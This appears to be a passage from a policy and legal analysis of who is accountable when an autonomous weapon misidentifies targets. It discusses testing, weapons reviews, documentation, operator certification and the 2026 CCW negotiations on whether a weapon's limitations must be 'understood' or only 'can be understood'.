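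The operator may still get the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a complex system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. She argues that public accounts of both focused more on operators' errors than on the systems that had confused them. Douer and Meyer add that operators may wrongly blame themselves.

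Military cases support part of this claim. Officials blamed human error for the Vincennes shootdown, but the Navy didn't discipline anyone, and the captain later received a medal for his service in command. The Patriot crews had acted as they were trained to. An army may protect its operators in court and still describe an accident without faulting the design, and then nobody has much reason to fix the design.

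More depends on what the commander knew, but she can be reckless without having known about tractors. If she knows that nobody has told her how the weapon behaves in snow, and that there are farms in the valley, she knows there is a serious risk. Launching without asking, when she has two hours to spare, could then be reckless and not just careless. Many legal systems also treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it. But if she asked and the technical desk lied to her, she has no guilty knowledge.

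Her superiors may be guilty through command responsibility, which makes military commanders liable for crimes by forces under their effective control. Under the Rome Statute, they are liable if they knew or "should have known" about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This is a lower standard than for the person who carries out the attack. It would cover a general who ignores reports that several units keep launching recklessly over snow. However, it requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a weapon can't commit one. If the operator and the commander made honest mistakes, the general is not liable under this doctrine, however badly he ran the system that misled them.

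### Programmers and companies

An engineer who deliberately trained a weapon to attack civilians could be guilty of a war crime, even if the person who launched it knew nothing about the training. The Rome Statute covers people who commit a crime through someone else, whether or not that person is guilty. The engineers in the invented case are in a very different position because they recorded the snow result in a report, which their employer kept. A manager who removed the result before the sale did something worse, but he may have wanted only to make the sale, and prosecutors would struggle to prove he knew civilians would die.

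Such a case is harder to make because the manager may have edited the report in peacetime, and a war crime has to be connected with an armed conflict. Several other people also made decisions between his edit and the attack. A conviction is still possible. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch and his deputy to death for supplying Zyklon B gas to Auschwitz, knowing that the SS used it to murder people. The court acquitted the firm's technician, Joachim Drosihn, after hearing no evidence that he could have influenced or prevented the supply. By the same reasoning, a junior programmer who reported a fault and was overruled has a good defence. The executive who overruled her is easier to convict, but only if he knew about the crimes his product would help to commit. His knowledge of an error rate would be much weaker evidence against him than Tesch's knowledge of the murders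 was.

The ICC can't try companies, but some national courts can, and a company may have all the facts even when no single employee does. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what a bank's employees knew, because companies divide duties into small parts. In 2010 another appeals court refused to do so in a case about false claims by SAIC, a government contractor. Even the first court's approach only combines knowledge within one company, so it wouldn't help if the recogniser and the camera came from different firms that each knew only half of the snow problem.

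Victims could also sue for damages. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military supplier escapes liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. A company that hid the snow result would lose this defence, so suppliers have a reason to disclose the dangers they know about.

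A court might dismiss a lawsuit by the farmer's family. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of the victims sued the US government and companies that had helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims because they arose from combat, and it extended this protection to the companies. The government may have a better case against a supplier that falsified its results, but any damages would go to the government, not the family.

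### The state

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, an influential statement of the law, a state is responsible for the conduct of its officials and armed forces. Additional Protocol I has a similar rule for armed forces. The family's government would not have to identify the official who lied, but it would have to show that the state broke a rule, such as the duty to take precautions. This would be easier to show if the ministry hid the snow result than if the company did.

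States may pay compensation without admitting fault. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians who died on Flight 655, but did not accept legal liability. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that such payments can't replace criminal trials, because compensation repairs harm but does not condemn the wrong or punish the person who did it. Their argument is strong when someone has lied about a test result, but weaker when everyone acted in good faith, because then nobody deserves punishment.

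The American law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would have to pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even if no one acted wilfully. A stricter version would make the state pay whenever its weapon wrongly killed a civilian, whatever anyone knew. It would apply even if nobody had ever flown the weapon over snow, and would give the state a reason to test it there before a war. However, states would have to agree to the rule, and those with the most autonomous weapons would have the most to pay. A rich state might also decide that compensation for occasional civilian deaths was cheaper than testing in winter.

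## Testing, legal review, documentation and training as remedies

Testing a weapon in winter solves only part of the problem, because someone still has to give the commander the results in a form she can use. If nobody has flown the weapon over snow, there are no results to give her. The usual remedies either move information from one group to another or limit the harm when information is missing. How much they would help in the valley depends on whether anyone already knew about the tractors.

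| Remedy | Who informs whom | If the designers know about the tractors | If nobody knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended operational environment | Designers and reviewers inform commanders | Keeps the weapon out of snow, if the statement excludes snow | Helps only if untested conditions count as excluded |
| Operational testing | Crews and testers inform designers and buyers | Shows whether crews can use the warning | May reveal the error |
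| Weapons review | Designers and testers inform reviewers, who set restrictions for users | Can bar use over snow | Can demand a test over snow |
| Documentation | Designers inform everyone else | Carries the warning | Can list snow as untested |
| Designers' staff in units | Each side informs the other | Can answer the commander's question that day | May recognise the first failure |
| Operator certification | Instructors inform unit commanders | Shows whether a crew can apply the warning | Hardly helps |
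| Limits on time, area and targets | Nobody; the commander restricts the weapon | Reduces the harm | Reduces the harm |
| Incident reports | Units inform designers | Show how often the error happens in use | Turn the first accident into a warning |

### The intended operational environment

Jonathan Kwik's intended operational environment, introduced earlier, is the most complete of these because it commits programmers, reviewers and commanders to a single statement of conditions. Designers build and train the weapon for those conditions, testers validate it in them, and reviewers assess whether it is lawful to use there. The commander then compares them with the place and time of the planned use. In his article for the Lieber Institute, Kwik offers this as an answer to the "infinite variance" of possible inputs, since the state tests a limited set of conditions well and gives no assurance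 about how the weapon will perform in others.

The commander can rely on the reviewers' assessment of the weapon for attacks within the statement, but she still has to assess each attack herself, including whether the civilian harm would be excessive. An attack outside the statement isn't automatically unlawful, but nobody has assessed the weapon for that use. She would need good evidence of her own, or limits so tight that the weapon's mistakes could do little harm.

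Kwik adds flowcharts that take a commander and her legal adviser through the targeting rules. Some arrows end in "REJECT USE", so they can rule out an unsuitable weapon early. He also proposes a chart that weighs the advantages of AI against the difficulty of using it lawfully, which should make the commander ask whether an ordinary missile would do.

### A suburb in December

Suppose an army buys a loitering weapon that searches for lorries carrying rocket launchers. Its statement is Kwik's example: "medium-to-low-density towns and suburbs, against regular forces, daytime, no extreme weather". The engineers trained it on summer footage of six suburbs, and in trials it wrongly flagged 2% of ordinary lorries. A commander launches it under conditions that fit the statement, at eleven on a clear morning over a suburb where an enemy brigade has parked its launchers.

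She launches another at 3.45 p.m., half an hour before sunset. The weapon can search for an hour, but the statement covers only the first half of its flight, so she has to check the conditions for the whole hour.

Steady rain has also set in. Few people would call it extreme, but drops on the lens might affect the recogniser more than a gale would. The statement should describe how weather affects the camera's images, since the weapon depends on them. Measurable conditions would be better, such as visibility above two kilometres, light above 1,000 lux and no snow on the ground.

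The enemy also adapts. After losing ten launchers, its crews cover the tubes with builders' tarpaulins and park among removal vans. The designers chose the condition "against regular forces" because regular armies use standard launchers that look like the ones in the footage. The enemy is still a regular army, but its launchers no longer look that way, so the weapon finds fewer of them. If the designers retrain it to flag covered loads, it may start attacking builders' lorries, and the tests behind the statement will no longer apply to it.

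### Who notices that a boundary has been crossed?

Sunset is easy to handle because a light sensor on the weapon can detect it and end the search. The crew can see the rain but may not realise that it matters. Intelligence analysts will probably be the first to see the tarpaulins, in reconnaissance photographs, but they may never have read the statement. The crew would struggle to notice the tarpaulins, because a weapon that finds nothing looks the same whether the suburb is empty or the launchers are covered. The designers would understand the problem immediately if someone told them.

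The army could therefore name a person to check each condition, set how often to check it, and decide in advance what happens when it fails. Engineers could also add software that warns when a scene differs from the training footage. The software might warn of fog but might well miss the tarpaulins, because the footage probably included plenty of covered civilian lorries.

A unit can also check the weapon without knowing what has changed, by flying it with the warhead disabled over traffic that the crew can identify. Suppose the crew checks 50 ordinary lorries and grounds the weapon if it wrongly flags three or more. If the weapon still wrongly flags 2% of lorries on average, the crew will ground it needlessly about 8% of the time. If that rate has risen to 10%, they will catch the change about 89% of the time. This is one of the few measures that could reveal, on the day of an attack, something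 that neither the designers nor the operators know, though it takes time and safe airspace, and the enemy may see the aircraft.

Kwik's statement also doesn't show the commander how quickly performance falls beyond the boundary. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines reliability as performance "under given conditions", while robustness includes performance "outside intended operating conditions". Tests within the suburban statement's limits measure only reliability. If wrong flags rise from 2% to 3% after sunset, the late launch was a minor error, but if they rise to 30%, it was a grave one. Testers could measure the increase by running some trials just outside each limit.

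### Testing with the people who will use the weapon

In an operational test, ordinary crews use the weapon in realistic conditions against people playing the enemy. American law bars a major programme from full production until such a test is complete. It also bars the supplier's staff from taking part, except to do work they would do in combat. The rule is sensible because an engineer who helps the operator interpret what the weapon detects can make a poor manual look adequate.

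A test could measure the knowledge gap by giving 20 crews only the manual and another 20 the manual plus a day with the designers, then presenting each group with 200 wrong dives to stop. If the manual-only crews stop 90 and the others stop 150, the manual failed to convey knowledge that would have helped crews stop about 60 more. If both groups stop 90, either the designers had nothing useful to add or the crews had no time to use what they learned. There seems to be no public record of an autonomous weapon being tested this way.

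Operational testing is also the best chance of discovering something that nobody knew, because crews do things that designers didn't expect. But it reveals little if the range has no snow, the mock enemy never uses a tarpaulin or the crews are better trained than those who will fight. Purchasing officials can still buy the weapon despite a bad result.

The Pentagon's plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command would put much of this work close to the users. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the team preparing the command is to prototype a way of buying weapons that connects operators, developers and manufacturers. A joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment together, so instructors might hear about failures directly from testers. However, the command would also be under pressure to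 field weapons quickly, which would give its testers more reason to overlook a failure than testers outside it would have. Its approved mission, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, is partly to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap unmanned systems.

### Weapons reviews and what triggers a new one

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether the law would prohibit a weapon "in some or all circumstances", so a reviewer can approve it for some uses and bar others. In *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, US military lawyers Cherry and Johnson describe a review of the weapon's main purpose or the "range of circumstances for which the weapon was designed". Specifying an intended operational environment is one way to record that range. Cherry and Johnson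 add that states outside the Protocol arguably also have a duty to review weapons, because customary law already forbids them to use unlawful ones.

Cherry and Johnson conclude that American rules on buying, reviewing and using these weapons are enough to ensure lawful use. They compare an autonomous system to a platoon of Marines, who receive a mission and some limits and then decide how to carry it out. The comparison overstates what the machine can do, because Marines who find deep snow where their orders assumed dry ground will usually notice and can radio for advice, whereas the recogniser may carry on regardless.

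The lawyer who reviews the weapon also depends on the file. She can demand a winter test if the file lacks one, but she may not notice the gap if she doesn't know that snow can affect a camera. She therefore needs an engineer who didn't work on the weapon to read the test logs with her. Even a good review may not reach the commander, because Article 36 doesn't require a state to publish the result or pass it on to its own troops.

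Updates are harder to handle because someone has to decide which ones need a new legal review. The ICRC's 2006 guidance calls for reviewing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function. A retrained tank recogniser still has the same function, even if it now makes different mistakes. The US directive requires new testing after a change in the system's operating state, a trigger that suits learned software better.

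A recent American memorandum aims to speed up reviews and approvals for counter-drone weapons. The official release, published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, describes its original terms. The armed services are not to repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk". Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the necessary information. Officials who refuse a request to use such a weapon must give written reasons, and approvals can be conditional or temporary when tests show that the risk is manageable. Vincent (2026) reported in November that Hegseth had reissued the memorandum, in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

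It is reasonable not to repeat reviews of an unchanged weapon. Sharing finished reviews, which the memorandum also requires, could help a second lawyer notice what the first one found. But officials often can't tell whether an update creates a new risk until they have tested it. Reviewing every update isn't practical either. If designers updated a weapon every fortnight and each legal review took 10 days, the weapon would be under review for most of its service life.

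Comparing the errors of a recogniser's old and new versions takes little work and could show which updates deserve a full review. Suppose the army keeps 10,000 recordings of objects that are not targets and runs each new version on all of them. The old and new versions each wrongly flag 200, so the error rate is still 2%, but only 50 of the errors are the same. The update has removed 150 errors and introduced 150 new ones, and a reviewer can check whether the new ones have something in common, such as hay bales under tarpaulins. If only a change in the overall error rate triggered a review, the update would reach the troops without one. The comparison can't detect errors on objects missing from the recordings, so it works better for knowledge gaps than for shared ignorance.

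It also depends on the army learning that the system has been updated. The White House memorandum requires contracts or other means to prevent companies from materially modifying an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. That should stop silent updates by suppliers, but the memorandum doesn't require anyone to tell a crew what changed.

### Documents, and people to explain them

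Civilian AI developers often publish a "model card", a short document listing a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. A card for the tank recogniser would need to list the conditions in which it worked, those in which it failed, and those in which nobody tested it. Without the untested conditions, a manual would not show operators what the designers don't know either. Each new version should come with a note of the errors that have appeared or disappeared.

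A Pentagon rule that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets that they use "to generate or test software", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These records would help an investigator trace faulty code. But the rule covers software generally, and the records stay with the evidence about the software, so an operator is unlikely to see them. Even if she did, she would learn little about how a weapon treats objects such as tractors.

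A person can answer a question that the manual's author didn't foresee. If one of the weapon's engineers served with the unit, the commander could ask whether the weapon had ever flown over snow and get an answer in seconds. The engineer would also see how crews really use the weapon. This kind of contact helped shape Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in Donbas, and it grew one application at a time as units asked for more. Some US Army units told the same researchers that they were still struggling with ill-fitting versions of their own tactical software. These cases concern usefulness more than accuracy, so they don't show that having engineers with a unit prevents wrong attacks.

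Sending engineers into the field also creates problems. A civilian engineer who adjusts a weapon's settings for a particular strike may be taking a direct part in the fighting, and civilians lose their protection from attack while they do that. An engineer employed by the supplier also has a reason to play down faults. If he explains the snow problem only in conversation, the unit may lose the warning when he goes home, so someone has to write his answers down and send them to other units.

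### Certifying operators

Certification should show that a crew can use the weapon safely, and an army has to act on the result, for example by barring crews who fail from using it. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* distinguishes several ways a user can be ignorant of a system: the user may be poorly trained, understand the system incompletely, not know how it makes decisions, or misjudge what it can do. A written exam on range and endurance would detect very little of this ignorance. A better exam would have the crew supervise simulated attacks and stop the wrong ones.

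That exam needs to include many wrong attacks. Suppose a crew must stop at least 80% of them to pass. If the exam contains only 10, a crew that stops 60% on average will pass about one time in six. If it contains 40, the same crew will pass less than one time in a hundred. The certificate should also lapse when an update changes the errors the weapon makes.

American officials want to make this work a career. Vincent reported that the team preparing the new command was due to direct the armed services on career fields and job ratings for robotics by 4 December 2026. Specialists who spend years with one type of weapon should learn more about its failures than soldiers who rotate out after six months. They would still need the designers' test results, because years of training on dry ranges would not show them how the weapon performs in snow.

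General courses on AI help least. The White House ordered a curriculum on the capabilities and limitations of current AI for national security staff. A commander who takes it may learn to ask where a recogniser's training footage came from, which is somewhat useful. But she won't learn about the tractors from it, and if nobody knows about them, the course doesn't reduce the damage.

### Limits on time, area and target

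A limit on where a weapon can search works even if everyone is wrong about its software. If the commander confines it to a walled depot with no civilian vehicles inside, it can't mistake a tractor for a tank, however badly its recogniser performs in snow. The limit works only if the commander knows what is in the depot and the weapon stays there. The weapon's navigation may depend on satellite signals, which an enemy can jam, so it could stray outside.

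Time limits help because an area can change while the weapon is searching it. Suppose civilian vehicles enter a stretch of road at random, on average once every 20 minutes. If the weapon searches for 10 minutes, there is about a 39% chance that at least one will enter during the search. Over an hour, the chance is about 95%. The commander can see that the shorter search is safer without knowing whether the weapon would attack those vehicles.

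Limits on target type protect civilians less than they appear to, because an instruction to attack only tanks relies on the same software that confuses tanks with tractors. Such limits work much better with a weapon like the Harpy, which searches for hostile radar signals.

All these limits reduce harm without adding to anyone's knowledge, but they also make weapons less effective. A weapon that searches for only 10 minutes will miss a column that arrives after 15. A commander who is unaware of a knowledge gap has no reason to choose tight limits, so armies could set them by default and require designers and testers to justify loosening them.

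### Reports from the field

When a weapon fails in an unforeseen way, a report from the unit may be the designers' first chance to learn about it. Reporting matters more for software than for most equipment because every copy may have the same fault. If a force launches 20 weapons a day and takes a month to act on the first report, it will launch about 600 more weapons with that fault. Designers may need weeks to fix it, but a ministry could warn other units the same day.

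CSIS recommends systematic analysis after missions, so that a force learns how its autonomous systems behave and where they fail. This would catch mistakes that crews didn't think were worth reporting. The analysis requires recordings, so a loitering weapon should transmit its last images before it hits, or a second aircraft should film the result.

In American civil aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can often avoid a penalty, which encourages reporting. Armies could copy this for near misses and for mistaken dives that a crew stopped in time. They can't promise the same protection after a civilian death, because they may have to investigate it as a possible crime. Reports of near misses would still be very valuable, since there are probably many more near misses than civilian deaths and the footage survives.

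The designers also have to act on the reports. The White House memorandum defines "AI incident response" to include detecting and analysing technical malfunctions, but none of its published orders uses the term. A classified annex may use it. A workable rule would require the designers to reply by a deadline and notify every unit with the same version, including those of foreign customers.

### The rules in force

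The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) has the most specific text on what operators should understand. It requires training and doctrine that cover a system's "functioning, capabilities, and limitations", and a screen that is "readily understandable to trained operators". Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a full-page flowchart for officials and a working group to guide them through the reviews, but set no major new limits on weapons.

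That text may not last. In June 2026 the White House gave the department 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but there seemed to be no public report of a new version by early December. Gallego (2026), a US senator, doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis and asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire. Other proposals would change which systems the directive covers. CSIS wants it to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would extend it to mission planning. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* proposes only tighter definitions, because people who confuse the categories can overlook dangers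 when they deploy a weapon. If the directive covered targeting software, staff who use the software would have the same duty to understand it.

Britain's JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, covers military AI generally, not just weapons. It applies a principle from a 2022 policy that AI systems and their outputs must be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals". Designers have to include ways to achieve that understanding, so the duty doesn't fall only on instructors. The wording also covers more people than the American text, since a purchasing official or a reviewer can be a relevant individual, but it is vaguer about what they should know.

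Australia described its "system of control" to the Geneva experts in 2019. The system starts with design, testing and legal review, continues with training and certifying personnel and setting limits for each operation, and ends with an evaluation afterwards. It covers nearly all the remedies discussed here, in a sensible order. But the description was written to explain the system to other governments rather than to give crews rules to follow, and it includes no test of whether an operator has understood a particular weapon.

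None of the three gives a measure of understanding. Training could count as "adequate", and a system as "appropriately" understood, after a week of exercises covering known failures or after one slide on bad weather. A state could, for example, require every commander to be able to name the conditions in which her weapon has failed and those in which nobody has tested it.

The public knows very little about compliance. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said the department couldn't comment on the directive's review process for any particular weapon. Three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still called the department "largely unforthcoming". Congress gets more information, because the department must report to it every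 year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records a newer duty to notify Congress when officials waive the directive's review, and the same section adds legal reviews to the annual reporting.

Published studies don't fill this gap. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* analysed the official rules and deliberately left out how people apply them. Some of the rules are also hard to obtain. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an unpublished American targeting doctrine from April 2026 that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Britain and Australia don't normally publish their weapons reviews. So outsiders can check that these countries promise to train their operators, but not whether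 any operator has learned where a weapon fails.

### No time to read, and documents as legal cover

Many officers would object that commanders already have too much to read. Kwik shares this worry, which is why he wants checklists, and it is a good reason to choose warnings carefully. A warning belongs on the commander's page if she can recognise the condition it describes and would act differently as a result. "Mistakes tractors for tanks on snow" passes this test, but a table of six accuracy measures probably doesn't.

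Her staff can read the rest in advance. An officer who checks the statement against the forecast every morning could tell her early in the day that the weapon is unsuitable for the valley. This works less well in a surprise attack, and it gives whoever shortens the documents a lot of power. The staff therefore need access to the full test results, so they can find the snow result even if the page omits it.

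The other objection is that designers and officials will write these documents to protect themselves. The *Boyle* ruling rewards suppliers for warning the government, so a company has an incentive to warn about everything. Its statement might exclude snow, rain, fog, dusk, dust and covered vehicles, until almost every launch was at the commander's risk. A ministry that wants to use the weapon widely has the opposite incentive, and might approve a phrase like "no extreme weather" because it excludes so little. Either way, the file would look complete to a court, but the commander would know hardly more than before.

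Abandoning the documents would leave investigators with even less evidence. A ministry could require the documents to give the number of trials next to each condition, so that readers can distinguish "failed in 5 of 50 trials" from "not tested". It could also record how often units launch the weapon in conditions the statement does not cover. If a unit does so most of the time, officials should widen the testing or stop issuing the weapon to it. Auditors could also ask a few commanders where their weapon fails, rather than relying on the file.

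## International negotiations on understanding and control

American, British and Australian rules bind only those countries' own forces. If a company in one of those countries sells the valley weapon abroad, what the buyer's commander learns about snow depends on the contract and her own ministry. An international rule could require every state that accepted it to make sure users understand their weapons. The Geneva draft of December 2025 contained something close to such a rule, but the text the experts adopted nine months later seems to require less.

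### What the December 2025 draft asked of states

Article 36, the organisation that introduced the term "meaningful human control", told delegates in 2025 that such phrases are only an "overarching shorthand". According to Reaching Critical Will, it argued that more specific obligations, including rules on understanding the weapon, were needed to give them substance.

The firmest provision in the GGE on LAWS draft was a ban on using an autonomous weapon whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. The ban doesn't specify who must anticipate the effects. The company's engineers could have foreseen that the valley weapon would dive on tractors, so a lawyer could argue that its effects were foreseeable even though the commander had not foreseen them. The draft's measures on human control partly fill this gap by calling on states to ensure that "those responsible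 for their use" can adequately anticipate and control the effects.

States should also ensure that a weapon's capabilities and limitations "are understood", by testing it and giving commanders and operators guidance and training. This wording also leaves some doubt about who has to understand the weapon. The mention of commanders and operators suggests that they must, but a ministry could claim that it complied because its testers understood the snow result and its manual mentioned bad weather.

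A separate list, meant to promote accountability, added understandable interfaces, written instructions, and training in what the weapon can and can't do in the circumstances where the state expects to use it. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had argued that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control, and it welcomed this list.

The draft also encouraged governments to share their weapons review practices, bearing in mind national security and "commercial restrictions on proprietary information". That exception covers only voluntary exchanges between governments, so a ministry cannot use it to justify keeping a known failure from its own commanders, though the draft does not explicitly forbid doing so.

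All these provisions except the ban used "should". Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked delegates to delete the words that set testing, training and understanding apart from states' legal obligations, because the coalition wanted a binding instrument to require all three.

### From "are understood" to "can be understood"

UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the adopted report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The account below is based on drafts and machine-generated transcripts rather than that report, so its wording and paragraph numbers may differ in places from the final text.

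In July 2026 the chair circulated a draft with requirements that went beyond understanding. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), paragraph 39(c) of the draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A traceable weapon keeps records that let investigators reconstruct what it did and why. The ICRC thought this paragraph and the ban on unpredictable effects together put the existing prohibition of indiscriminate attacks into practice.

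Delegates debated these terms on 2 September, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Peru wanted states to guarantee that a weapon's capabilities and limitations are "fully understood". Britain wanted a weapon's behaviour to be explainable to the people who decide on its development and use. Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security objected that the chair had dropped the word "variable" from the description of the environments in which states should test. They warned that without it, a state could test in a narrow range of conditions that didn't match real operations. The company in the invented case did this when it concentrated on dry, open country.

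The next morning the chair presented a revised draft, which would ensure only that the weapon "can be understood". "An understanding is difficult to ensure," he explained, according to the United Nations transcript of that session. He called this change a small amendment. The draft also dropped the word "explainable".

The amendment is larger than it sounds. If states have to ensure that a weapon's limitations *are* understood, somebody has to have learned about them. If the limitations only have to be *capable* of being understood, the duty is mostly about the weapon and its documents. The two wordings would give different results in the valley:

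| Situation | "Are understood" | "Can be understood" |
|---|---|---|
| The commander has learned that the weapon mistakes tractors for tanks on snow | Met | Met |
| The result is in an annex that she has never seen | Not met, if users are the ones who must understand | Arguably met |
| Nobody has flown the weapon over snow | Not met | Arguably met, since a trial would reveal the problem |
| Nobody can predict its behaviour over snow even after trials | Not met | Not met |

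The new wording still counts against a weapon that nobody understands, including its designers. The revised draft also seems to have kept the separate calls for testing and training, so a state that gave its commanders no instruction would still not meet them. But the change removes the duty to achieve a result. A state could comply by building an understandable weapon and running a course, without ever finding out whether anyone had learned where the weapon fails.

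The chair was right that no ministry can guarantee what a commander understands. Ministries can't guarantee that their pilots fly well either, but they still test them and ground those who fail. The draft could have met the chair's objection without lowering its aim by calling on states to take all feasible steps to ensure that the people who decide on an attack understand the weapon.

### The last arguments over the text

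That afternoon the United States accepted that states should ensure a weapon can be understood, but wanted the text to add that the purpose was to comply with international humanitarian law. Ireland and Pakistan were open to this. Switzerland replied that the paragraph used "should", so it could include measures that served other purposes too. The US addition matters little for the farmer in the valley, because a commander needs to know the snow result to apply the targeting rules properly. It would have mattered for the Tornado's crew, because targeting law mainly protects civilians and people out of the fight. A duty limited to legal compliance might not require a state to warn a Patriot crew that its computer could mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile.

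The United States also preferred to delete the paragraph on predictable, reliable and traceable weapons, and Israel agreed, saying it was unclear what standards these words set. Türkiye objected that nobody can guarantee absolute predictability in a system that learns, and asked for a qualifier such as "adequately". Pakistan answered that it wasn't seeking absolute predictability, but that users can't anticipate a weapon's effects if its behaviour is unpredictable. It also doubted that anyone could ensure accountability without traceability. Chile, Austria, Peru and Stop Killer Robots regretted the loss of "explainable", according to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon.

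The American delegation also said it could not accept the paragraph on reviewing modified weapons. Brazil called the paragraph "absolutely central" and recalled that the Americans had earlier suggested alternative wording. Without such a paragraph, a state could more easily treat a weapon as unchanged after retraining its target-recognition software, even if it now attacked different kinds of objects.

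The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. When the chair presented it a week later, he described a requirement that a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances "can be understood", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He didn't mention predictability or traceability, and it is unclear whether those words remained in the text after the last night of drafting.

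The ban on weapons with unpredictable effects may have changed as well. On 3 September the United States said the ban overlapped with neighbouring paragraphs. By the next day the paragraph on legal reviews had moved from number 38 to 37, so delegates had apparently cut or merged an earlier paragraph. Austria later complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that a few delegations introduced at the last minute.

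### Could users be informed without the source code?

Shortly before the report's adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that nobody should read it "as requiring the sharing of proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets". Türkiye also said, according to the United Nations transcript, that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

The commander needs to know where the weapon fails and where nobody has tested it, but she does not need the source code. The company can give her this information without revealing how it built the recogniser.

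A buyer's engineers can also learn a lot by testing a working copy of the weapon's software on their own pictures, without access to the code or the training footage. Suppose the recogniser wrongly flags 10% of farm vehicles on snow, and the engineers show it 50 such vehicles. The chance that it flags none of them is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so they would almost certainly see the problem, but only if they thought to test on snow.

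Training data is most useful for showing testers what to consider. An engineer who looked through the company's footage might notice that every field was dry. A summary that counted the images by season, terrain and type of object would show the same thing without giving the footage to a rival. The summary would not reveal a problem that fits no category, such as a reflection from stained glass, but someone looking through thousands of images probably wouldn't notice it either.

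The phrase "proprietary technologies" is more troublesome because a company might try to apply it to its test logs. Türkiye didn't mention test results or specify whom states would not have to share with. A future instrument could protect source code and training data and still require suppliers to give error rates, test conditions and known failures to the forces that use their weapons.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

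States that wanted a treaty had considerable support by November. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. The UN General Assembly had already called on the parties to work towards completing that text "with a view to future negotiations". Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted the negotiations finished within a year. In their joint appeal, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), they accused some states of using the convention's consensus rule to block progress.

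The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker mandate. A group of experts will have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The conference's president told reporters that it settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had refused "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible.

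A majority of countries supported a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one. Russia had told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, since existing law already applies, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. It wanted the wording "encouraged to" instead of "should" for the accountability measures, which in the December draft included interfaces and training. The United States was less dismissive of the text and considered it a sufficiently robust basis for further discussion, but wanted it to state the law accurately and to allow for states that have joined different treaties.

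Austria argued in September that another round of deliberation would not solve the outstanding issues, but the outcome in November was close to another round. China and Britain had both asked for a new mandate that could win wide agreement. The director of Stop Killer Robots, quoted in News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), warned that postponing a binding instrument puts civilians at risk.

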